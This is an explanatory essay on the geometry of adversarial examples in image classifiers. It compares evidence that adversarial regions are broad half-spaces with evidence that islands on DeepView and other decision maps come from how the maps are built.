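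| Network and data | Neighbour score, L2 distance only | Neighbour score | Data-point score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (2020) | 18.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% | 83.3% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST (2020) | 66.1% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| AlexNet, three ImageNet classes (2019) | 39.5% | 79.1% | 90.7% | 54.4% |

Using the classifier-dependent distance raises the neighbour score from 18.3% to 96.3%. With L2 distance alone, the ten CIFAR-10 classes are almost randomly mixed on the plot. But the classifier-dependent distance was built to bring images with the same label together on the plot, so a high score doesn't show that they are close together in the input space.

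The held-out score matters more for reading a patch, because nearly all pixels lie between the plotted images. On CIFAR-10, about one in six held-out images gets a reconstruction with the wrong label, and on ImageNet nearly half do. Even this score covers only positions where a real photograph was placed, so it doesn't measure how reliable the colours are in the empty areas. It is also an average, and one adversarial example among 301 images makes up 0.3% of the total, so the map could be badly wrong around that example without visibly affecting the scores.

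### The same patch from a flat boundary

The network labels the adversarial ship "car", and Schulz and colleagues included it among the images that the inverse projection had to reproduce. If the reproduction is accurate, the pixel at the ship's position must have the car colour. The pixels right next to it must have that colour too, because the blend and the network's scores change continuously from pixel to pixel. The colour returns to "ship" at the surrounding positions because other ships are there. The map would therefore naturally show a patch of car colour, whatever the car region looks like in 3,072 dimensions.

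A two-dimensional plot can show an island even when the classifier has none. Suppose a classifier labels an input "ship" if one coordinate, t, is positive and "car" if t is negative, regardless of the other coordinates. The boundary is flat, and the car region is half of the input space. Suppose also that the plot has an adversarial example just past the boundary, with t = −0.1, at its centre, and four correctly labelled ships with t = 1 placed one unit to the left, to the right, above and below.

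Now apply DeepView's formula with a = 10, b = 1 and the same σ for all five points. At the centre, the adversarial example has 73.3% of the blending weight and the ships share the rest. At the position of each ship, the adversarial example has 7.5%. Only t affects the label, so it is enough to find the t-coordinates of the learned points, θ_A for the adversarial example and θ_S for each ship. To reproduce the data they must satisfy

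0.733 θ_A + 0.267 θ_S = −0.1
0.075 θ_A + 0.925 θ_S = 1.

The solution is θ_A ≈ −0.55 and θ_S ≈ 1.13. (The learned points overshoot the data to make up for the blending.) Where the adversarial example has a share s of the weight, the generated image has

t ≈ 1.125 − 1.671 s,

which is negative only if s is above about 0.67. That happens within about 0.17 units of the centre. The map shows a small, nearly round patch of "car" with "ship" on every side, and the wall behind it is perfectly flat.

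From the adversarial example, one can move away from the boundary indefinitely without leaving "car", and about half of all random steps stay in the class, so the patch is neither an isolated component nor a pocket. The map doesn't show this because none of the generated images lies further past the boundary than the adversarial example.

The size of the patch also depends on the arrangement of the plot and on the blending weights:

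| Change to the example | Distance from the centre to the edge of the patch, towards a ship |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| Adversarial example 1 unit past the wall instead of 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Ships 2 units away on the plot instead of 1 | 0.32 |
| σ of the adversarial example halved | 0.22 |

Only the change in the second row moves anything in the input space. Spreading the ships out on the plot nearly doubles the width of the patch, even though the classifier and all five inputs stay the same.

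The sequence of labels at markers 2 to 5 may have the same explanation. In the example, moving in a straight line across the plot from the left-hand ship to the right-hand one produces images that start at t = 1, cross the wall to t = −0.1 and come back, so the labels run ship, car, ship. A straight line between the two ships in the input space would never touch the wall. The path from the plot crosses it because the inverse projection bends the path to pass through the adversarial example.

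The real car patch may not be an artifact, because a true pocket around the adversarial ship would produce the same map, and so would an isolated component. A map fitted without the adversarial image would be more informative. Its pixels in that area would show blends of the surrounding photographs, mostly ships, so any car patch there would at least not be guaranteed by the way the map was made.

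### How λ affects where the image lands

The example used an assumed position for the adversarial image. On a real map, UMAP computes that position from distances that depend on λ.

Consider the flat wall again. Write J for the sum of Jensen-Shannon changes in crossing from a certain "ship" to a certain "car", which is between 0.83 and 1.11 depending on how finely the steps divide the crossing. The line from the adversarial example to a ship at L2 distance e_S crosses the wall once. The line to a car at L2 distance e_C stays on the car side and, if the network is certain all along it, adds no change in output. The two DeepView distances are then

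(1 − λ)J + λe_S to the ship, and λe_C to the car.

The ship is closer if e_C − e_S is greater than J(1 − λ)/λ. This threshold is 4J when λ = 0.2, 0.54J when λ = 0.65, and 0.25J when λ = 0.8. At λ = 1, the classifier has no effect, and the adversarial example joins the images it most resembles pixel by pixel. Since an adversarial ship is still almost exactly a photograph of a ship, a high λ tends to put it among similar ships, where it shows up as a patch of a different colour, while a low λ tends to put it among the cars, where its colour matches its surroundings. LucaHermes likewise writes in the program's instructions that a smaller λ normally pulls points further into their class clusters, and that if λ is too small, the clusters collapse and show no other structure.

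Schulz and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept the largest that did not noticeably lower the neighbour score. This gave λ = 0.65 for both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. It's a sensible rule for an informative plot, but it has no connection with whether adversarial examples are really on islands. (Nor does 0.65 mean that L2 distance supplies 65% of the total, because that also depends on the units of the two distances.)

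The adversarial ship's position on the map may still carry some information about the classifier. If straight lines from it to real cars pass back through the ship region, as they would if it sat in a tube of the car region, each line crosses the boundary between the regions twice, while a line to a real ship crosses it once. The adversarial ship would then land among the ships even when λ is low. A patch that persisted at low λ would suggest that the car region's boundary isn't flat there. It wouldn't show that the region is in pieces, because a curved path might connect the adversarial ship to the real cars without crossing the boundary.

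### Later maps

Maps of text classifiers show the effect of λ on real data. In *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) applied DeepView to BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a small classifier then labels. They mapped the embeddings rather than the sentences themselves, because there is no obvious way to blend two sentences, and they replaced L2 distance with cosine distance, which compares directions. In one setting, they trained only the classifier and left BERT unchanged. At λ = 1, the vote among neighbours on the plot disagreed with the classifier 27% of the time on average, and the labels for a set of film-review sentences looked randomly scattered. At λ = 0.8, with the same classifier, the disagreement fell to 2% and the film-review sentences formed clear areas.

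When Roberts and colleagues trained BERT itself on a task, λ made little difference, with average disagreement of 2% at λ = 1 and 1% at λ = 0. The classifier on top of these models is a single linear layer. With two labels, its boundary is exactly flat in the layer's input space, so an enclosed patch on a map of that space could only come from the projection.

They also hid one adversarial sentence, a negative review with a meaningless web address added, among 5,000 ordinary ones. On the map, drawn at λ = 1, they searched the pale areas, where the classifier is uncertain, starting with the largest. The adversarial sentence was the fifth one they inspected. The map helped them find it by showing a zone of low certainty rather than an island of the wrong colour.

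Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, used DeepView to compare a standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a version whose first layer had more and larger filters, followed by a step that keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. When an attacker could change each coordinate by up to 1/255, the new layer raised accuracy from 12.4% to 55.1% under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 83.1%. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced accuracy with the new layer to zero.

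Suresh and colleagues mapped both networks with the same 300 adversarial samples. The standard network misclassified most of them, and its regions were scattered over the plot, while the version with the new layer misclassified far fewer. They take this as a sign of more robust decision regions. But the map mostly reflects the difference in accuracy, because each mislabelled sample adds a patch of the wrong class's colour. A network that mislabels more samples will tend to have a more broken-up map even if its boundaries are just as smooth.

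Their maps of unaltered images support this reading. In these maps, the standard network had clearly defined regions, more so than the network with the new layer. Its map of adversarial images was scattered, even though its decision regions in the input space were the same and only the selection of images had changed.

Newen and Müller's *Unsupervised DeepView* instead colours the plot by how unusual each place is, so that it can be used without class labels. It combines the model's uncertainty with an estimate of how many dimensions the data have around each point, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. A patch on this map marks unusual data and does not directly show a decision region.

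Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) used DeepView in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* to check their procedure for finding points on a decision boundary. On simulated brain images with 5,290 coordinates, the points the procedure found landed in the pale zone between the classes on a DeepView map. This is weaker evidence than it seems if the map was fitted to those points, because the network is undecided about them and the map would have to be pale there anyway.

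In one of their tests, the data formed a spiral in two dimensions, and a small network classified 99.5% of the points correctly. A program called SplineCAM can compute the exact boundary for such a network, and the search procedure of Morasso and colleagues found the same curve. DeepView put the boundary in the wrong place. The data were already two-dimensional, so the error must have come from the way DeepView rearranges the points and blends between them, not from losing dimensions.

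## The case that adversarial regions are broad and continuous

A flat boundary can produce the same patch on a DeepView map as a real pocket. Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued that real networks behave much like the flat boundary. In their view, adversarial examples fill "broad subspaces", and the direction in which someone moves an image matters, not the exact point where it ends up.

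### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, where w is a list of weights. Adding a change η to the input changes the score by w·η. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the most effective choice is to move each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

ε · m · n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

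A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, each change adds only about 0.0003, but together they add 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel out and the score typically moves by 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072.

An attacker needs to get only some of the signs right. Suppose a change of 0.5 in the score flips the label. If a share p of the signs is right, the score moves by (2p − 1) · 0.96, so any 76% of them are enough. More than 10^730 sign patterns meet that condition, but they make up only about one in 10^190 of all patterns, so random noise practically never produces one. But they all lie in a single half-space, where a straight line between any two points stays in the adversarial class.

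Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately build them from units that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one step of the fast gradient sign method caused a maxout network, a deep network of piecewise linear units, to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also attacked a network of radial basis function units, each of which responds only to inputs near a particular point. That network misclassified 55.4% of the altered images, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%.

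To compare the view that adversarial regions are broad with the view that they are small pockets, Goodfellow et al. moved an MNIST image of a 4 back and forth along the fast gradient sign direction and recorded the scores of all ten classes at each distance ε. The scores changed in nearly straight segments. The network gave the correct label only in a short stretch around the original image, and the wrong labels beyond it held over a wide range of ε, "not in fine pockets". On this line, the correct class looks more like an island than the adversarial class does.

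The trace covers one image and one line. It shows that the adversarial region is long but not that it is wide, because a line running lengthwise down a narrow tube would also stay in the adversarial class for a long way.

Agreement between networks is better evidence that the region is wide. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. When both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial basis networks, the figure was 54.3%. Tiny pockets particular to each network would hardly explain this agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues think networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, although they say this doesn't account for every shared mistake.

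### Church windows

A slice can show the width of an adversarial region as well as its length. In 2016, David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow published a kind of slice that researchers call a church window. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) explains that the name refers to colourful stained glass.

The original image is at the centre of the window. The horizontal axis follows an adversarial direction u, such as the one given by the fast gradient sign method. The vertical axis follows a direction v at right angles to u, and *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) describes picking v at random.

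In a typical window, the correct label fills one side and a wrong label fills most of the other, with a nearly straight vertical boundary between them. A flat boundary would produce this pattern. If F is the lead of the original class over the adversarial one, and w now stands for the weights of F, then

F(x + αu + βv) = F(x) + α w·u + β w·v.

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction v is nearly orthogonal to the weight vector w, so moving up or down in the window hardly changes F. If the weights are normally distributed and u is the fast gradient sign direction, the boundary in the window typically tilts less than one degree from vertical.

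If most adversarial regions were pockets, the window would show closed spots of the wrong colour surrounded by the correct colour. A tube along u would appear as a horizontal band. When half-planes keep appearing for different random choices of v, the region is unlikely to be a pocket or a tube smaller than the window.

For each adversarial direction, *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) drew four windows, each with a different random vertical axis. It compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that had an extra "dustbin" class for unfamiliar inputs. The second network assigned most of the areas that fooled the ordinary network to the dustbin class. This suggests that ordinary networks extend their classes over large areas because they have no other label for those areas.

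The pattern depends on including an adversarial direction. In his lecture slides *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) contrasts these windows with slices along random directions to argue that adversarial examples aren't noise.

*DeepAdversaries* notes that the widths of areas in different church windows aren't comparable, because each image's axes have their own scale. A window's appearance also depends heavily on the choice of plane. In *Multi-attacks* (2023), a computer search adjusted both axes of a slice through a picture of an airplane until the areas of the slice formed a drawing, with a tortoise-shaped area that an ImageNet classifier labelled "turtle" and surroundings it labelled "daisy".

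The tortoise doesn't discredit the half-planes, because their vertical axis was random and not chosen to produce a certain picture. But it does show that the classifier's boundaries are far from flat in some planes, and *Multi-attacks* describes a very large number of regions around each image. A half-plane describes the nearest wrong class well in most directions, but not everything around an image.

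### A boundary that tilts towards the data

Flatness explains how an adversarial region can be broad, but not why it begins so close to natural images. Tanay and Griffin questioned the pocket explanation and also rejected the linear one.

Their main objection to the linear argument is that the score w·x also grows with the number of inputs. In the worked example, a change of 0.96 in the score can alter the classification only if the image's score is within 0.96 of the boundary. Suppose the two classes differ by 0.2 in every pixel, always in the direction of that pixel's weight. Each class's score is then about 3.07 from a boundary halfway between them, and changes of 8/255 per pixel cover less than a third of that distance. Adding pixels increases this distance and the change in score in the same proportion.

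Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. For each size, they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the training data. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test images required changing the small images by an L2 distance of 4.6 and the large ones by 31. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

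They also built a problem where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random static on the left half and either black or white on the right half, depending on the class. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weigh all the pixels on the right equally. Moving a black-sided image across the boundary turns its right half grey and then white, so a person would change the label too.

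These results show that linearity and many dimensions are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. They are not evidence against broad adversarial regions, and more dimensions do widen the gap between the effects of deliberate and random changes.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary tilts. Suppose all the data lie near a horizontal line in a plane, with class A centred on (−1, 0) and class B on (1, 0). A vertical boundary through the origin is one unit from each centre. If we rotate the boundary about the origin by θ, it still separates the classes along the line, but its distance from each centre shrinks to cos θ. The distance is 0.16 at 81 degrees and 0.017 at 89 degrees.

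Tilting the boundary barely reduces accuracy if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees for a bell-shaped cloud of data whose variance across the line is a millionth of its variance along it. The increase changes the labels of only 0.2% of the inputs but brings the boundary more than six times closer to points on the line.

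Overfitting can cause such a tilt. In support vector machines, regularisation limits how closely the classifier fits the training examples. As Tanay and Griffin reduced it on the 3s and 7s, the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages grew from about 4 to 83 degrees. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

They then returned to the black and white images and replaced 5% of them with static. A classifier tilted by about 87 degrees if it had to fit every training image, and by 3 degrees if it could ignore some. The more tilted classifier had adversarial examples with faint, noise-like changes, much like those of deep networks.

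A nearest-neighbour classifier can memorise an odd training example by putting a small island around it. A linear classifier has to move its whole boundary to fit the example, which may bring a vast region of the wrong class close to every image.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a non-linear version of the same problem, but their experiments cover only linear classifiers. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) provides a small test with networks. Its data lie on a flat plane in three dimensions, and a wavy curve divides the two classes. The safest boundary would pass through that curve at right angles to the plane. A network trained against changes perpendicular to the plane learned a boundary close to this, but networks given ordinary training or standard adversarial training did not.

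### Room for error off the data manifold

If the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, a network can label every natural image correctly and still make mistakes just off the manifold, where it had no training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the codimension, the number of dimensions of the input space minus that of the manifold. The higher the codimension, the more directions lead off the manifold.

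Their simplest data set consists of two circles with the same centre, one for each class, with radii of 1 and 3. In three dimensions, we can put both circles in the plane z = 0 and write r for the distance from the vertical axis. The best boundary is an upright cylinder with r = 2, which stays one unit away from both circles. But the training data constrain the network only at z = 0, so it could equally well learn the cone

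r + 10z = 2,

with the outer class wherever the left side is greater than 2. Horizontal slices show what goes wrong:

| Height of the slice | Where the inner class lies | Labels of the two circles, shifted to that height |
|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | r < 2 | Both correct |
| z = 0.15 | r < 0.5 | Both "outer" |
| z = 0.2 | Nowhere | Both "outer" |
| z = −0.15 | r < 3.5 | Both "inner" |

Every training point is now only 0.1 from the boundary, although the classifier makes no mistakes on the original circles. The slice at z = 0.15 shows the inner class as a small disc surrounded by the outer class. This disc is a cross-section of a solid cone that widens downward without limit, so it is not an isolated component.

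In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, small networks trained on the circles became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose. They also measured the angle between each adversarial change and the normal directions, those perpendicular to the circle at that point. Nearly all the angles were below 20 degrees, and most were below 10. But in a space with many dimensions, almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to a circle, so random directions are a necessary comparison:

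| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of the normal directions | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The attacks clearly favour the normal directions at low codimension, but at codimension 500 they align with them less than expected by chance. The normal directions also include the one that points straight from one circle to the other, which is the only normal direction at codimension 1. The angles therefore can't show that the attacks move away from both classes.

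Adversarial training on data like this leaves most of the space around it uncovered. In another experiment, the two classes were flat squares two units apart, and 450 training points were spaced so that balls of radius 1 around them covered both squares. At codimension 500, those balls fill less than 1% of the space within one unit of the squares. Networks trained against attacks of size 1 were still vulnerable to smaller attacks, and they became more vulnerable as the codimension rose.

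High codimension leaves room for errors, but it doesn't make every type of classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier was almost perfectly accurate on the adversarial examples made for the circle networks, because its cells extend far out in the normal directions. The codimension account also doesn't predict whether a network's errors in the unconstrained space form one broad region, as in the cone, or many small pockets.

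### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture natural images as a thin sheet within the input space. They predict that early in training, the decision boundary moves close to the whole sheet and runs almost parallel to it, which they call clinging. The boundary would then develop shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side.

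They compare the boundary to a sheet of metal under a hammer. Each misclassified image pushes the nearby boundary towards the image and slightly past it. Images of one class push it up and images of the other push it down, so it ends up close to the data everywhere. The score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, so shallow dimples can separate neighbouring images of opposite classes.

On this account, "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" lie above and below the sheet, and the network classifies them as cats or guacamole although a person wouldn't. An attack moves a cat picture a tiny distance straight through the boundary, instead of the much longer distance along the sheet to real pictures of guacamole. This would also explain why adversarial changes usually look like noise.

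Shamir and colleagues observed this directly in low dimensions. They trained a two-layer network on points of two classes arranged along a line in a plane, and another on a chessboard pattern of clusters on a flat sheet in three dimensions. In both cases the boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then developed gentle dimples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, which is consistent with the boundary first moving close to the data but doesn't show the boundary's shape.

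For natural images, they estimated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They ran one attack freely, one that could move only along the estimated sheet, and one that could move only at right angles to it. If the boundary is flat and has no special orientation relative to the sheet, the square-root rule of Fawzi and colleagues predicts how much further the attack along the sheet must go. The table gives distances as multiples of the free attack's distance:

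| Data | Dimensions of the sheet and the space | Predicted, along the sheet | Measured, along the sheet | Measured, at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

The attacks barely need the directions along the sheet. But only on CIFAR-10 is the boundary more nearly parallel to the sheet than chance would make it, so the other two results don't favour clinging over an ordinary flat boundary. The estimate of the sheet is also rough. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, compared with about 0.3 between an image and its adversarial version. (The squared error they list implies a gap of only about 0.55, but that is still larger than 0.3.)

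The model may also explain a surprising experiment from 2019. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on adversarial images with their adversarial labels, so every cat was labelled as something else. The network still did well on ordinary test images. They concluded that adversarial changes contain "non-robust features", patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class.

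In the dimpled picture, a cat starts just above the boundary and the attack pushes it just below, where it is labeled "guacamole". The new network has to put its boundary above the altered cats, which is roughly where the old boundary was, so unaltered cats are still on the "cat" side. Both explanations work only if the adversarial side of the boundary is systematic. If the adversarial images came from arbitrary pockets peculiar to the first network, training on them should have done little to help the new network classify real cats.

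### Testing the off-manifold accounts

The best test uses images whose true manifold is known. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) created such a set, SineNet, and trained a model on 66 million examples. Ordinary adversarial examples were still common, and they were definitely off the manifold. Confining the attack to the manifold made it over 90% less effective, as did adding small perturbations to the training data. The images that remained vulnerable were close to the true boundary between the classes, and people also found them harder to classify.

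The evidence is less clear for other data. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold in two ways, using real and synthetic data, and found that attacks along it succeeded more often than attacks off it. This doesn't directly contradict Shamir and colleagues, because they measured how far an attack must move an input, and attacks along the manifold can succeed often by moving it further. But it does mean that attacks can fool a network without leaving the manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reviews linearity, boundary tilting, the dimpled manifold and non-robust features as explanations for adversarial examples, and treats the question as open.

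### A broad region that looks like a patch

The dimpled manifold model makes the clearest prediction about islands, which is that there are none. If the boundary is a single dimpled surface z = h(x, y), with "ship" above it and "car" below, then the "car" region is connected, however complicated the dimples are. From any car point, we can move straight down until we are below all the dimples along the way, then sideways, and then straight up to any other car point.

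On the sheet of natural images, at z = 0, the same region may look like a set of islands. Take

h(x, y) = −0.1 + 0.3 · exp(−(x² + y²)).

On the sheet, "car" is a disc with a radius of about 1.05, surrounded by "ship". Slightly more than 0.1 below the sheet, everything is "car". A ship at (5, 0, 0) therefore has an adversarial example at (5, 0, −0.12), nearly four units from the edge of the disc.

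Suppose we colour a surface that follows the sheet but dips to pass through this adversarial example. The surface crosses the boundary at the bottom of the dip, so it shows a second, much smaller patch of "car" among the ships. Yet we can move from the adversarial example sideways to (0, 0, −0.12) and then up to (0, 0, 0), in the middle of the disc, without leaving "car". The picture can't show this path because it leaves the coloured surface almost immediately.

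## The case that islands on a map come from how the map is made

In the last example, a patch appeared because the coloured surface dipped to pass through an adversarial example. That surface was invented, but decision maps of real classifiers also colour surfaces, and the number of islands on them can change drastically even when the classifier stays the same. Scatter plots and slices have different faults, so the meaning of a patch depends on the kind of picture it appears in.

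### Scatter plots show dots, not regions

A scatter plot made with a program such as UMAP shows each input as a dot coloured by its label. The space between the dots has no colour, so the plot doesn't show decision regions. An "island" on such a plot is a dot, or a small cluster of dots, among dots of another colour.

Where an adversarial image lands on a map can depend on a detail of how the map is made. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, attacked the 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that an 18-layer network labelled correctly. For each image, they projected the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer onto a plane. They then checked how often the unaltered image nearest to an adversarial image on the plot had the label that the network gave the adversarial image.

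For an attack that repeats the fast gradient sign step up to ten times, UMAP scored 99.5% when it arranged the ordinary and adversarial images together. Nearly every adversarial dot sat beside a dot of its adversarial class. When Steinberg and Munro fitted UMAP to the ordinary images alone and added the adversarial ones afterwards, the score fell to 13.8%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from random placement among ten classes. For a variant of UMAP that uses a neural network to place the dots, the same change lowered the score only from 99.0% to 97.7%. The activations were the same each time, yet adversarial examples seem to blend into their new class in one plot and to be strays in another.

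### Slices are exact but narrow

A slice does colour the space between inputs, but whether an adversarial region appears in it depends on how someone chose the plane.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance δ. A plane through the image cuts the boundary along a line. If the plane contains the direction of the shortest adversarial change, as a church window roughly does, that line is also at distance δ. A random plane contains very little of that direction. In d dimensions, the probability that the line comes within a distance R of the image is

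(1 − δ²/R²)^((d−2)/2).

For CIFAR-10 the exponent is 1,535. If a random slice extends in every direction to ten times the distance of the nearest boundary, it has about a one in five million chance of crossing that boundary. The chance is 2% at 20 times the distance and 38% at 40 times. Shamir and colleagues measured a distance of about 0.3 on CIFAR-10, so a slice would need to extend about 14 units for a 50% chance. At 14 units, a typical colour value has changed by a quarter of its full range.

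A random slice that shows only one colour is therefore no evidence that adversarial examples are rare or far away. A slice chosen to pass through an adversarial example has to show the adversarial class, so only the shape of the coloured area is informative. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) similarly criticized earlier research for looking only at low-dimensional subspaces or small balls. They argued for examining more directions and greater distances.

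Most slices also have limited resolution, because the usual method classifies a grid of points and can miss any strip narrower than the spacing. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which found the true boundary on the spiral data where DeepView got it wrong, avoids this problem for networks built from piecewise linear steps. It calculates exactly where a slice crosses the flat-sided cells in which such a network is linear. The program starts with a polygon in the chosen plane. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the polygon into smaller ones. Within each smaller polygon the first layer is linear, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines there and cut it further. SplineCam repeats this through the remaining layers, then solves for the line in each final polygon where two classes tie.

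Four rectified units can compute F = 1 − |x| − |y|. They switch on or off along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which divide the plane into quadrants. In the upper right quadrant, F is 1 − x − y, so the decision boundary, where F = 0, is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Three more segments complete a diamond around the origin. This boundary is calculated from the formula, so it has no sampling error.

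With more inputs the outline is still exact, but it describes only one plane, as in the tube example, and it takes time to compute. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 cells for a single-layer network with about 8,000 inputs, and about seven minutes to find 1,000 cells for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues also replaced a step in VGG16 that takes the maximum of neighbouring values with one that takes their average, so the exact outline is for a slightly altered network. The cells are not decision regions, since many neighbouring cells have the same label. One slice through a small MNIST network contained 8,814 cells. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves slices with more than two dimensions to future research.

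In one of their experiments, they trained a network to distinguish two kinds of cat and drew the same slices at several points in training. Between the 100th and 150th pass through the data, the boundary moved out of one slice, so that slice showed only one class even though the network still had two.

### How Telea's group makes a decision map

Decision maps are meant to cover more of the input space than a single plane through it does. Much of the work on them comes from Alexandru Telea, a visualization researcher at Utrecht University, and his collaborators. In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) first project the data onto a plane, using any projection method. They then train a neural network called NNinv to turn positions on the plane back into inputs. For each pixel, they collect the data points that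 landed there and generate more inputs if there are too few. The classifier labels them all. The pixel's hue shows the label, and its colour is weaker where the labels disagree.

They made 112 maps by combining 28 projection methods with four types of classifier. The data were pictures of T-shirts and ankle boots that a flat boundary can separate, and all four classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. One of them, logistic regression, always has a flat boundary, so a faithful map should show two solid areas with a simple line between them. UMAP and another popular method, t-SNE, came close to this. Several other methods, including two kinds of random projection, did badly at producing two compact areas. A map can therefore break up a classifier's regions even when the classification problem is very easy.

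On all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, even the five best projection methods produced many small islands. Rodrigues and colleagues give three possible reasons for an island. The projection may have put an input beside others it doesn't resemble, the classifier may have misclassified similar inputs, or similar inputs may belong to different classes and the classifier is right to separate them. To distinguish these cases, they marked the misclassified test images on the map. Some islands surrounded one misclassified image, but others contained none, and two of the five methods produced many islands without errors.

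They also built a filter for islands that come from the projection. For each plotted input i, they compare A, its k nearest neighbours on the plane, with B, its k nearest neighbours in the input space:

J(i) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The score is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they share no members. Removing the 15% to 20% of inputs with the lowest scores got rid of many small islands and left the large areas mostly unchanged. This suggests that poor placement caused many of the islands. But the filter ignores labels, so it could also delete an input that sits in a real pocket if the projection misplaced it.

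The same paper also shows the opposite error, in which a map hides nearby classes. For each pixel, Rodrigues and colleagues used an adversarial attack to estimate the distance to the nearest boundary in the full input space. On Fashion-MNIST, this distance was very small for most pixels, because almost every input had an adversarial example close by. Pixels deep inside a solid area of colour were nearly as close to a boundary as those at its edge. The adversarial classes were presumably just off the surface that the map shows.

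A supervised version from 2022 trains the projection and its inverse together as an autoencoder that learns to reproduce the inputs and predict their labels. Its maps have smoother boundaries, but users can no longer choose the projection.

### Three methods, three sets of islands

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, compared the 2019 method, the supervised method and DeepView. They trained four classifiers on each of four data sets: phone sensor readings, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and news reports. DeepView couldn't handle one type of classifier on these data, so they produced 44 of the 48 planned maps.

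The 2019 method did best on MNIST, the supervised method scored highest on Fashion-MNIST, and DeepView did best on the news reports, where the 2019 method failed. Each method also had its own visual style, whatever the classifier. DeepView drew blobs, the supervised method drew star-like rays, and the 2019 method drew more irregular shapes. If the shapes came mainly from the classifier, they should not depend so much on the method.

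One of their tests covers the pixels between the plotted inputs, which DeepView's quality scores left out. The test projects the input generated for a pixel back onto the plane, then generates a new input from the point where it lands. If the classifier gives the two inputs different labels, the map is inconsistent. On Fashion-MNIST, DeepView scored about as well as the supervised method at the positions of real inputs but much worse across all pixels.

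The 2019 method drew islands that contained no data points. Wang, Machado and Telea say that it is hard to tell from the map whether these islands exist in the input space. Many pixels in such empty areas changed their label on the first round trip, and on the phone data one empty area corresponded to inputs very far from all the training data. These islands are weak evidence about the neighbourhood of any real input. DeepView's island around the adversarial ship, however, contains a real input with a surprising label, and only the colours around that input are in doubt.

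### Every tested map is a surface

In the same paper, Wang, Machado and Telea took a three-dimensional data set and plotted the inputs that the map pixels represent. All three methods had coloured only a surface running through the data, so the maps left out the rest of the space.

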